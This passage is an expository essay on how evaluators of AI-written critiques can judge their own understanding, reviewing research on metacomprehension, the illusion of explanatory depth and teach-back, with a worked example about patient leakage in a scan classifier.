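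In the 2003 experiment, postponing the keywords also changed other intervals, such as the time between writing them and rating the article. In *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) varied these intervals separately and found that only the one between reading and writing mattered. Students who read keywords written by someone else did not judge their understanding any more accurately, and neither did students who only made their ratings later. Readers apparently have to try to produce something themselves and notice how it goes.

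Silently recalling a text may not be enough to improve people's judgments of how well they understood it. In a preregistered experiment, Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, had people read five short passages about minerals. Some then had to recall each passage in their heads, spending about 20 seconds on each, before judging how well they understood its main terms. Their average gamma was .21, compared with .16 for people who judged without this step, a difference well within chance. The test came a week later and asked only for facts stated in the passages, so the result provides little evidence about inference. But it gives some reason to have evaluators write their answers down.

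A critique is also much shorter than an encyclopedia article, so Karl could probably recall the keywords "patients", "split" and "leakage" the next morning without knowing how a shared patient raises a score. If so, recalling them would falsely reassure him, and he would learn more from trying to write out the steps.

### Summaries, diagrams, maps and rereading

Written summaries work much like keywords. *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Anderson and Thiede, 2008) found that, among 87 college students, writing summaries made self-judgments more accurate only when students wrote them after a delay. Students who waited based their judgments more on the gist of a text, while those who wrote immediately relied more on details. Readers need not be aware of this change. In the 2010 study by Thiede and colleagues, students in both conditions said they had based their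 judgments on how much they could recall, but the amount they recalled was a better guide after the delay.

Readers can fill in a diagram of the causes and effects a text described, also after a delay, and see which links they are missing. An evaluator who can fill in the scan study's random split and inflated score, but not the steps between them, learns that they cannot yet explain how the split inflated the score.

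Concept maps, which show the connections between ideas, do not need a delay because readers draw them while reading and have to work out each connection to draw it. Redford and colleagues (2012) found that seventh graders who drew their own maps judged their understanding more accurately than a control group, but those who received finished maps did not. An AI critic that supplied a diagram with each critique might therefore do little to help evaluators judge their own understanding, even if the diagram made the critique easier to follow.

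Rereading can help people judge their own understanding without giving them a new task. On a first reading, much of their attention goes into following the text, and a second reading leaves more of it free to notice what doesn't make sense. The benefit seems to go mainly to people who need the spare attention. In a 2008 experiment, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede found that after rereading, people with weak working memory or weak reading skills judged their understanding as accurately as the others did. Several later studies found no benefit.

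Self-explaining while reading should produce situation-model cues directly, but it may also take up the attention readers need to notice them. In Jaeger and Wiley's 2014 study, students who self-explained were, if anything, less likely to base their judgments on these cues.

In all these tasks, people may also misjudge what they produce. De Bruin and colleagues describe an experiment in which students recalled the definitions of scientific terms and then rated their own answers. The students were confident whenever they recalled any definition, right or wrong. Showing them the correct definition helped somewhat, but they still often gave themselves credit for answers that were entirely wrong. Their overconfidence nearly disappeared only when the researchers broke the correct definition into separate ideas and asked whether each one was in the answer. An evaluator checking their own account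 of the scan flaw would likewise do better with a list of its steps than with a model answer.

### Telling readers what the test will ask

Readers may have good cues but ignore them because they think comprehension means remembering the text. Griffin and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling readers what the test would require. In their first experiment, 120 students read six texts, including the one on volcanoes, and predicted their scores. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the tests would measure memory for specific details and another that they would measure the ability to "make connections across different parts of the text". Both groups also answered sample questions about other texts, of the type they had been told to expect. A third group heard only that there would be a test.

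Every student then took both types of test. Students in the third group, like those who had expected a memory test, predicted their memory scores more accurately than their inference scores. Only the students who had expected to make connections predicted their inference scores more accurately.

A second experiment separated the description from the sample questions. The description worked on its own, but the samples did not. Students who saw only sample inference questions still made predictions that fitted their memory scores better than their inference scores, possibly because they took the samples for hard memory questions. The groups had only 20 students each, so the results need repeating, especially the finding that samples alone did not work. That finding suggests that giving evaluators a few practice questions won't be enough unless someone also explains what the questions are meant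 to test.

In a third experiment, the students learned what to expect only after they had read all the texts. The instruction still worked, though somewhat less well. It came too late to change how they read, so it must have changed which cues they used to make their predictions. The fourth experiment, with 160 students, combined the instruction with self-explaining. Each improved accuracy by a similar amount, and students who received both did better than those who received only one.

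### How large the effects are

The researchers who found the average accuracy of .24 also did a meta-analysis of these methods the same year. It included 28 effect sizes from 2,236 participants and covered keywords, summaries, diagrams, concept maps, rereading, self-explaining and instructions about the test. Average accuracy was .14 in the control groups and .41 in the groups that used one of the methods. Read as gammas, these figures correspond to ordering about 57% and 70% of pairs correctly. The control average is lower than .24, probably because this analysis included only tests that required inference or application, which readers find hardest to predict.

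Readers who used one of the methods were more accurate than those who did not by 0.46 standard deviations (Hedges's *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average reader who used a method was more accurate than about 68% of those who did not. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, which is a sign of publication bias. Statistically filling in four such studies lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.41. Results varied a good deal between studies, and the .71 from the keyword experiments is far above what a typical study found.

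Instructions about the test had the largest average effect, but the differences between methods were not statistically reliable. All the meta-analysis's results on these instructions came from experiments by Griffin and colleagues, so no independent group had confirmed that the instructions worked better than other methods. Self-explaining was the only method that showed no reliable benefit on average. Only two studies tested it, and one found a clear improvement while the other, by Jaeger and Wiley, found a slight decline. This is too little evidence to conclude that self-explaining doesn't work.

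The methods improved comprehension itself much less, with a *g* of only 0.13, and keywords and summaries had no measurable effect on it. More accurate self-judgment doesn't by itself improve comprehension, because a reader who correctly sees that they didn't follow a text still hasn't followed it. The analysis also excluded studies in which people could study again before the test, which is when better self-knowledge would help.

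These methods also do not necessarily reduce overconfidence. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, by Waldeyer and Roelle (2020), and counts it as successful. Delayed keywords again helped people rank the texts, but did not reduce bias. Age or skill may also matter. *Generating Keywords Improves Metacomprehension and Self-Regulation in Elementary and Middle School Children* (de Bruin, Thiede and colleagues, 2011) found that delayed keywords helped sixth and seventh graders but not fourth graders, perhaps because younger children choose less informative words.

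A recent trial fits the earlier finding that waiting by itself does not help. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*, analysed results from 59 Chinese university students who read texts in Chinese and English. In the first session, students rated and took a test on each text straight after reading it, and their average gamma was .64. In a second session a week later, there were gaps between reading, rating and testing, and the average fell to .05. The fall could have several causes, because the test also came later in the second session and every student did the sessions in the same order. The result does not contradict the findings on delayed writing, because no one wrote keywords or summaries during the gaps. The trial also had some students guess a text's contents from its title and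 a short extract, but this did not help, as they averaged .33 and the others .37.

### Using this with evaluators

Even at the improved average, a reader who compares two texts misjudges which one they understood better about three times in ten. A ranking also doesn't show whether the evaluator understood either critique well enough to judge the work. An evaluator's own report, however carefully obtained, therefore can't replace a test, but it can help them decide which critique to reread before the test.

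Telling evaluators that they will face inference questions is still worthwhile because it takes only one or two sentences, requires no training or waiting period, and can be done after they have read the critique. For the scan study, the instruction might be: "The questions will be about other studies, and you will have to decide whether they have the same flaw." Karl might then realise that remembering the complaint is not enough. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a college course on research methods, Wiley and colleagues (2016) combined such an instruction with self-explaining, and students judged their understanding of the assigned reading more accurately, restudied it more effectively and scored higher on quizzes. No comparable trial has used critiques, and the instruction would probably stop working if evaluators learned that the questions never came.

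## The illusion of explanatory depth

To follow the scan critique, a reader needs some idea of how a classifier learns, which the critique does not supply. People tend to overrate this kind of background knowledge. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they can explain the workings of familiar things such as zippers, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. Asking evaluators to explain each flaw and then rate themselves again may not reveal which flaws they haven't grasped, because later experiments found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings for things they have not explained.

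### The original experiments

Both Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1, for a shallow understanding, to 7, for an expert one. Sample explanations of a crossbow showed them what low, middling and high ratings meant. They then went through five steps:

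1. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding of those again.
3. They answered a diagnostic question about each, which they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz repeated the procedure with a hand-operated air pump, they asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
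4. They read an expert's explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the item before reading.
5. They rated how well they understood it now.

The last two ratings are separate because the expert's explanation teaches people something. Someone may realise that they knew very little about zippers before the explanation, even though they now know a good deal.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations. Gaviria and Corredor report a drop of 0.49 standard deviations, which other researchers had calculated from two of the original studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average later rating was lower than about 69% of the first ratings. Rozenblit and Keil also ran the test with facts (such as national capitals), film plots and procedures (such as how to cook pasta). Ratings fell much less for facts and plots, and did not fall for procedures.

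### Why people overrate their explanations

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes of the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. One is that people confuse labels with mechanisms. Most complex things have parts within parts, and a person who can name the top layer tends to assume that they understand the layers below. Karl can use "training set", "test set" and "leakage" correctly without being able to say what leaks or how that raises the score.

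People also mistake what they can see for what they remember. They can work out much of a bicycle's mechanism by looking at it, and they believe they would know it without looking. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) cite an experiment by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. An evaluator who has the critique open may make the same mistake about its argument.

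Explanations have no clear end point, either. Someone asked for the capital of France knows when they have answered. But "The score is too high because the classifier has seen these patients before" could pass for a complete explanation, even though it leaves out why having seen a patient helps the classifier. A reader who doesn't know how much an explanation should cover can't easily tell that theirs is incomplete.

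The fourth cause is lack of practice. People recall facts and follow procedures every day, and they soon notice when they can't. They explain mechanisms much less often, so they have few chances to find out that they are bad at it.

Later researchers have proposed other causes, and Gaviria and Corredor say there is still no consensus. One popular explanation is that people fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena more highly when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. An evaluator might likewise feel they understand a flaw because the critic evidently does.

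Part of the illusion may come from an ambiguous question. A person asked how well they understand a zipper may think about how to use one. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their 83 students to rate only their understanding of a device's physical workings. With this instruction, the later drop in ratings was smaller for the zipper and disappeared for the air pump. Zemla and Corral had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 pictured devices. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw the devices whole but 4.22 among those who saw them with their parts exposed, apparently because many people don't think about a device's internal parts until they see them.

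Ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for tides and earthquakes, which people don't operate. But a very similar ambiguity arises with critiques. Karl knows that the purpose of the scan critique is to give him grounds to reject the 92% claim. If someone asks whether he understands the critique, he may sincerely say yes on that basis.

Expertise may not protect people from this illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own training, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how Wi-Fi works. A specialist will usually understand a critique in their field better than an outsider would, but may also overestimate their own understanding more.

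### How it differs from other kinds of overconfidence

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their knowledge of zippers more than their knowledge of capital cities or recipes. This is the main evidence that the illusion is more specific than general overconfidence, which would affect all these subjects equally. The illusion also differs from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it. Chromik and colleagues point out that the illusion, by contrast, affects almost everyone.

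Poor metacomprehension concerns a text that someone has just read, whereas the illusion usually concerns things people have known about for years. Unlike bias and relative accuracy, which depend on test scores, the illusion is usually measured as the difference between two self-ratings. If someone's rating falls from 5 to 3, they have changed their mind about how much they understand, but the 3 may still be inaccurate.

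### Doubting things one has not explained

The usual account of the drop is that trying to explain something exposes the gaps in people's knowledge of it. If so, explaining a zipper should make them less sure only of how zippers work. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this. Online participants rated their understanding of six things on a seven-point scale, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. The table shows the average ratings before and after.

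| Experiment | Thing explained | Things not explained | Control group (explained nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people, devices) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | none |
| 2 (327 people, devices) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 (264 people, mixed subjects) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

In the first experiment, people who had tried to explain one device, such as a zipper, also became less sure that they understood others, such as a helicopter. The second experiment added a control group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. Their ratings fell too, but by about half as much, so part of the usual drop comes from being asked twice. The researchers also told everyone in this experiment to rate their ability to state how each step causes the next. Ratings still fell, which makes it unlikely that people had misread the question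 the first time. The third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic policies, and people who had explained a zipper became less sure of how snow forms.

After subtracting the control group's drop, very little remains that could be due to gaps in knowledge of the thing explained. The remaining drop for that item is 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, which is well within chance. For the things people had not explained, it is 0.25 and 0.27. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied from item to item. People also seem to have been more likely to quit when asked to explain. In the third experiment, 119 people completed the explanation condition and 145 completed the control condition, so those who stayed to explain may have been unusually willing to question themselves.

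Wilson suspects that rating all six items on one page encouraged people to compare them. But in Wilson's own experiment, participants explained six of twelve devices, and their ratings of the other six fell even further. In a second experiment, some of the effect remained a week later and extended to devices that participants had not seen in the first session.

Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so on its own it should not lower the average across all items. But it could account for much of the change in one person's rating of one item.

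Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may hold a separate illusion about each subject, and failing to explain one thing may make them doubt the rest. Or people may only be overconfident in general, and any failed explanation reduces that overconfidence. In unpublished experiments by Roeder and Nelson, explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of other things by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so the ratings may fall even without a failed explanation. Perhaps being asked for a full explanation is enough to make people judge their knowledge by a stricter standard.

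### What a drop in confidence can tell a tester

Suppose Karl reads the three overlapping critiques of the scan study described earlier and rates his understanding of each at 5. He then tries to explain the one about shared patients and afterwards rates all three at 4. His lower ratings may be more realistic, but they don't show which critique he understands least. Rosa, who could explain the shared patients correctly, might lower her ratings in the same way. A drop after explaining may only reflect general humility, so a tester should not treat it as a sign that the evaluator has found a gap in their understanding of that flaw.

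The ratings carry some information specific to what was explained. In the third experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who explained how a speedometer works then felt they understood speedometers better and everything else worse, and the same happened with snow. In earlier work by Wilson and Jessecae Marsh, how far ratings dropped depended on how complete people thought their explanation was and on how many causal links it contained.

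A tester could therefore ask Karl to re-rate a critique he had not explained and see whether his rating of the explained one fell further. But with one person and a seven-point scale, a one-point difference could easily be chance, and even a reliable difference would not show which step of the argument he was missing. His written explanation might show this if someone who understands the flaw graded it, which is the idea behind teach-back.

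Lower confidence can also make people defer more to experts. In an earlier study, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain economic issues, such as how trade with China affects the US economy, and then told them what either economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain an issue, people moved further towards the economists' view than towards the same view from the public. They also did so after trying to explain how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists about trade is reasonable, but an evaluator is supposed to check the critic. If evaluators regard an AI critic as the expert, asking them to explain a flaw and doing nothing more could make them more likely to accept a false critique. No one seems to have tested this with critiques.

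### Political opinions

In the best-known claim about the effects of breaking the illusion, Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's entry on *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two replications, both marked as failed. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio reported three preregistered attempts and found no statistically significant result for any of the key effects. In a larger study in 2023, Walker and colleagues found that positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy. These results concern political opinions, which people may hold for reasons unrelated to how a policy works. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an evaluator who becomes less sure of their understanding will also become more cautious about their verdict.

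### Explanations of and by AI

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who had just received an explanation of an AI model. Participants played private lenders deciding on loan requests. A model predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment, and a spreadsheet shaded each fact about the borrower according to how much it had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding of the model out of 7 after each stage, except that the supervised group skipped the first.

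| Stage just completed | Supervised (40 people) | Alone (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing which answers were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants felt they understood the model better after reading the explanations, but after being examined their ratings fell below the online group's starting level. On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The participants had therefore learned something about the model, though much less than many of them thought. About three-quarters said they often explained complex things to other people, so this self-reported practice did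 not prevent the illusion.

Writing an explanation lowered ratings reliably only in the supervised group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with under seven in the online group. An evaluator who works alone and in a hurry may write a few sentences about a flaw and feel as sure as before. Answering the eight questions did not lower ratings in either group, even though most answers were wrong, but people lost confidence when they saw their results. Neither study had a control group who only repeated their ratings, but repetition alone is unlikely to explain the last drop in the online group, which was a full point. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, the control groups' ratings fell by less than 0.2.

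These explanations were shaded cells and numbers, whereas an AI critic now writes fluent prose and answers questions about it. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, studied a closer case. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same texts on a screen without being told where they came from, and a third had no texts. The students rated how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated it.

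Ratings fell most in the chatbot group. On a seven-point scale, they fell 0.54 points more than among students who had read the texts directly and 0.90 points more than among those with no text. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations, which were less accurate according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which reports on the same experiment. The information was identical, so something about getting it from a chatbot must have made the difference.

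The experiment can't show what that was, because only the chatbot group had to ask for the texts and only they knew that an AI had supplied them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Students who expected they could ask again may also have read less carefully. Either could happen to an evaluator who discusses a critique with the model that wrote it.

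A recent experiment shows the problem with stopping at people's first rating of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining the decisions of AI models, with and without a written commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI by 0.26. The gain in self-rated understanding was largest among people who had seen the fewest such charts before, and it statistically accounted for part of the gain in trust.

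Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. The commentary may well have helped, since the charts are hard to read. But Chromik and colleagues' online participants also rated their understanding higher when they first saw explanations, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings then fell by more than twice that much when they saw their test results.

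## Teach-back

A person's explanation of a flaw is more informative when someone who knows the subject listens and responds, as in teach-back. Doctors and nurses use teach-back to check whether patients have understood what they were told, and nearly all the evidence on it comes from health care.

### How the loop works

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a guide to teach-back. The clinician explains a small amount at a time, then asks an open question, such as what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. If the answer reveals a misunderstanding, the clinician explains the point differently and asks again until the patient can describe it correctly in their own words.

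*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* includes a script with two rounds of teach-back before a gallbladder operation. The surgeon asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives, listens, corrects specific points, and then asks for the whole account again. Patients in the comparison group were asked only "What questions do you have?" and "Do you consent to the procedure?"

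AHRQ warns that "Do you understand?" is not teach-back, because patients are likely to say yes whether or not they understand. In *Does that make sense?*, the physician Cliff Coleman (2026) gives shame as one reason and adds that good verbal skills can hide a lack of understanding. In the US surveys Coleman cites, more than 90% of respondents said clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. But in a study of the whiteboards beside 50 hospital beds, 55% of patients had trouble with at least one piece of jargon on them. The figures come from different patients, so they show only roughly how far such answers can mislead.

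Teach-back also differs from verbatim repeat-back, in which the listener repeats the same words. Repeat-back is a good way to confirm a telephone number, but someone can repeat a sentence perfectly without knowing what it means. Researchers don't always distinguish the two terms, and the largest consent trial used "repeat back" to mean teach-back.

In a clinic, the stated purpose of teach-back is to check how well the clinician explained something, and AHRQ advises telling patients so. With an evaluator, teach-back is instead used to check whether they understand the flaw well enough to judge the work.

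### Trials in health care

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a trial in which researchers at seven US veterans' hospitals randomly assigned 575 patients awaiting planned surgery to a computer-based consent discussion with or without repeat-back. Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign the consent form until they had satisfactorily expressed its key elements in their own words (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, 2014). All the patients then answered questions about their operation.

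The repeat-back group got 71.4% of the questions right and the other group 68.2%. The questionnaires had about 25 questions, so the gain was less than one extra correct answer, and repeat-back took 2.6 more minutes of the clinician's time. Similar shares of the two groups, 69% and 67%, strongly agreed that the consent discussion was easy to understand. But 80% of the repeat-back group strongly agreed that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69% of the others.

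The 71.4% figure is more worrying for anyone who wants to use teach-back as a test. Everyone in that group was supposed to have passed the check before signing, yet minutes later they got more than a quarter of the questions wrong on average. The questionnaire may have covered more than the key elements, and some clinicians may have accepted vague answers. Either way, passing the check did not guarantee a good grasp of the rest of the material.

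Reviews disagree about how well teach-back works. *Teach-back*, a systematic review covering many kinds of patients, found that 95% of studies reported the method was effective, but most measured learning immediately afterwards. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, cite a more recent meta-analysis of randomised trials with adult patients and their care partners. It found no consistent effect on knowledge, but weak evidence that people became more confident in managing their health and better at following advice.

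Şenol and colleagues' review covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, most of them parents. One trial tested recall two to three days after an emergency department visit. Of the parents who had received teach-back, a simplified handout and a dosing syringe, 71% could state a safe dose of a common painkiller, compared with 45% after standard care. But the researchers reached only 35 of the 66 parents in the first group and 62 of the 83 in the second, and parents who remembered the dose may have been more willing to answer.

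Two trials went beyond recall by checking the doses parents measured out. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4% of parents who had received teach-back got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than a fifth, compared with 47.8% of those who had received standard counselling. Carroll and colleagues (2024) checked doses measured at home about two days after children left hospital, and found errors in 30.4% of the teach-back group and 54.2% of the comparison group.

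Carroll and colleagues also asked parents to state the dose, and 93.4% of the teach-back group did so correctly. So some parents could evidently state the right dose but not measure it. Most of the errors must have been small, since the average error was only 1.0% of the dose. AHRQ reports that many patients who correctly say how much medicine they will take make mistakes when asked to show it, so it also recommends a "show-me" check.

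It is hard to tell how much of these gains came from teach-back, because in both dosing trials it was part of a package that included picture-based instructions and a demonstration. In the only trial in the review that isolated teach-back, 85 caregivers received visual guidance on how much fluoride toothpaste a child needs, and half were asked to teach it back. The amounts used by that half were slightly closer to the ideal, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In another small trial, on childhood diabetes, teach-back did no better than multimedia lessons.

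Results for patients' health are also mixed. Coleman cites studies in which teach-back cut hospital readmissions by up to 45%. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found that knowledge and self-care improved more consistently than readmissions did.

Measuring a dose correctly requires more than remembering it, but a parent can follow the procedure and give exactly five millilitres without knowing why ten would be dangerous. None of the nine trials tested whether people could explain why an instruction was right or apply the reason to a new case, as an evaluator of a critique must. The trials therefore support teach-back mainly as a way of teaching instructions. Its value as a test of understanding depends largely on how the listener marks the answer.

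### Marking an explanation of the scan flaw

Health care offers little guidance on how to mark teach-back answers. ASAHP's *PATIENT UNDERSTANDING IN CLINICAL PRACTICE*, a summary of a 2023 paper, notes that practical frameworks for assessing patients' understanding are considered lacking. But Coleman's draft policy for hospital discharge divides the answer into three parts, requiring patients to state their main problem, what to do about it and why doing it matters.

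A tester can do the same with the scan study. According to the critique, the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, so the 92% score partly measures how well the classifier recognises patients. Suppose the tester asks Karl and Rosa to explain this.

Karl says, "The researchers didn't separate their data properly. Some people's scans ended up in both groups, which is a form of leakage. So part of the result comes from the program recognizing the patients, and 92% isn't a reliable figure."

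Rosa says, "Most people in the test set also have scans in the training set. One person's scans look alike and nearly always have the same diagnosis, so the classifier can match a test scan to that person's training scans and repeat the diagnosis. It can't do that with someone new, so I expect it to get fewer than 92% right in a clinic. They should put all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set, and test it again."

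| Point | What earns the mark | In the critique? | Karl | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patients | Scans of the same person are in both sets | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| How the classifier exploits them | It matches scans of the same person, which usually share a diagnosis, and repeats that diagnosis | Only in part | 0 | 1 |
| Why the score misleads | New patients have no earlier scans to match | No | 0 | 1 |
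| Direction of the error | 92% is probably too high | Only implied | 0 | 1 |
| Repair | Keep each patient's scans on one side and test again | No | 0 | 1 |

Karl's answer is fluent, uses a correct technical term and contains everything in the critique. A marker grading on general impression might well pass it. Point-by-point marking gives it one out of five, because Karl says that the program knows the patients but doesn't explain how this helps it to diagnose them.

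Some of the five points are better evidence of understanding than others. Karl could guess the direction of the error, since critics of a reported score usually argue that it is too high. He could also have learned "split by patient" as a rule. The second point is the hardest to get without understanding the flaw, so a tester might require it for a pass regardless of the total.

Keeping the separate marks also helps, because evaluators with the same total can need different corrections. The evaluator described earlier who thought the classifier had memorised the test scans would get the marks for shared patients and direction, and lose the other three. Someone else could also score two out of five by naming the shared patients and the repair.

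In a second round, the tester would ask Karl how identifying the patient helps the classifier get the diagnosis right. If he replies "because it has seen them before", the tester would explain that one person's scans tend to carry the same diagnosis, and ask for the whole account again. Karl may now understand, but the tester has just given him the missing explanation, and he can paraphrase it as easily as he paraphrased the critique. Each round teaches him something and makes his next answer weaker evidence that he understood the critique, so the tester should record his first-round marks separately.

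### Paraphrase without understanding

Karl scored badly partly because the critique was short. If it had spelled out all five points, he could have reworded them one by one and scored five. The main weakness of teach-back is that someone who has just read an explanation can reword it from memory, which takes much less understanding than supplying a step the text left out. AHRQ tells clinicians to be suspicious when patients parrot their words, but clinicians who follow this advice can still miss patients who paraphrase well without understanding.

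A tester can try to prevent this by delaying the teach-back, hiding the critique, banning its key terms or asking follow-up questions. The trials above compared teach-back with other ways of teaching but didn't compare different forms of teach-back, so the case for each of these measures rests mostly on reasoning.

Delaying the teach-back should help because memory for wording fades faster than the situation model. But a two-sentence critique is easy to remember overnight, and waiting several days would hold up the work. Having the evaluator read several other critiques first would be faster, though probably less effective.

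Hiding the critique takes no effort and stops an evaluator from rearranging its sentences on the page, but it does little to stop them from repeating a sentence they read a minute ago. It also turns the check partly into a test of memory, which AHRQ says teach-back should not be. Patients may look at their handouts as long as they use their own words. For evaluators, a reasonable compromise is to take away the critique but leave the study in view. Rosa and Karl can then both look up how the team split the scans. Rosa can use that to work out the problem again, while Karl has to find the reasoning himself.

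A ban on key terms is easier to get around than it looks. If Karl couldn't say "leakage", "training set" or "recognise", he could say that the same people's pictures were in both piles and the program had already been given pictures of them. He would avoid every banned word without explaining how this produces a right answer. A ban also makes the test harder for specialists who use the terms precisely and for people with a small vocabulary in the language of the test. It may still be worth banning a label such as "leakage", because people can use it in place of an explanation.

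Follow-up questions look the most useful, because the tester can aim them at the missing step. They have to be open questions. "How does recognising the patient help?" requires Karl to supply the link, but "And do one patient's scans usually have the same diagnosis?" gives him the link and only asks him to agree. The tester also has to understand the flaw well enough to notice what is missing, which takes time, and the tester is probably busy. Even a short check is easily skipped. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

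If a tester has only a minute or two, hiding the critique and asking one open "how" question would probably catch most answers like Karl's.

### Whether a listener can tell

Teach-back assumes that a listener can recognise understanding in someone else's words. Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, tested this with teachers and 11- and 12-year-old pupils at Dutch primary schools. Each pupil read six texts of about 300 words. Some then listed up to five keywords for each text, some wrote a summary, and some wrote nothing. The pupils also answered five questions on each text. Their teachers, who had the texts and questions, saw any keywords or summary the pupil had written and predicted how many questions the pupil had answered correctly for each text.

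In a study of 14 teachers and 255 pupils, the teachers could not tell which texts a given pupil had understood best. Their average gamma was −.02, and it was no better when they had a summary to read (.04) than when they had nothing (−.09). The pupils' own predictions were slightly better than chance, at .10.

One possible reason was that teachers relied on what they already thought of the pupil. In a second experiment, 15 other teachers judged work from 20 of the pupils without seeing their names. They judged less accurately from summaries, which averaged 30 words, than from lists of four keywords. Their average gamma was .23 for keywords, which means they ordered about 62% of pairs of texts correctly, and −.10 for summaries, or about 45%.

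Some results are discouraging for anyone who plans to mark explanations. In the first experiment, teachers gave higher predictions for texts on which the pupil had listed more incorrect keywords. Two trained raters sorted the ideas in the summaries into categories such as "main idea" and "incorrect", but agreed on only 68% of them. Agreement was 66% after the researchers rewrote the instructions, so they gave up on analysing the summaries.

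Engelen and colleagues suspect that writers benefit from noticing how easily the words come, which a reader of the finished explanation can't see. If so, Karl may learn more from writing an explanation than the tester learns from reading it, if he is honest with himself about how the writing went.

These results are weaker evidence about evaluators than they appear. Children of that age write poor summaries even of texts they have understood. The texts were collections of facts with few causes and effects, and most of the questions were about information stated in the texts. The five-question tests were unreliable, which lowers the measured accuracy of any judge. The teachers also could not ask the pupils questions, whereas a clinician or tester can.

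Engelen and colleagues also cite research in which college students' summaries did predict their test scores, when researchers counted the ideas in each summary or compared it with a model. That favours a marking scheme over a general impression. Markers should also find it easier to agree on five specific points than on a category such as "main idea", but a tester should check this by having two people mark the same answers independently. It is also sensible to hide the evaluator's name. Teachers who knew the pupils predicted about three correct answers out of five, compared with about two for teachers who didn't, so knowing who wrote an answer may well affect how generously people read it.

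### People who understand but explain badly

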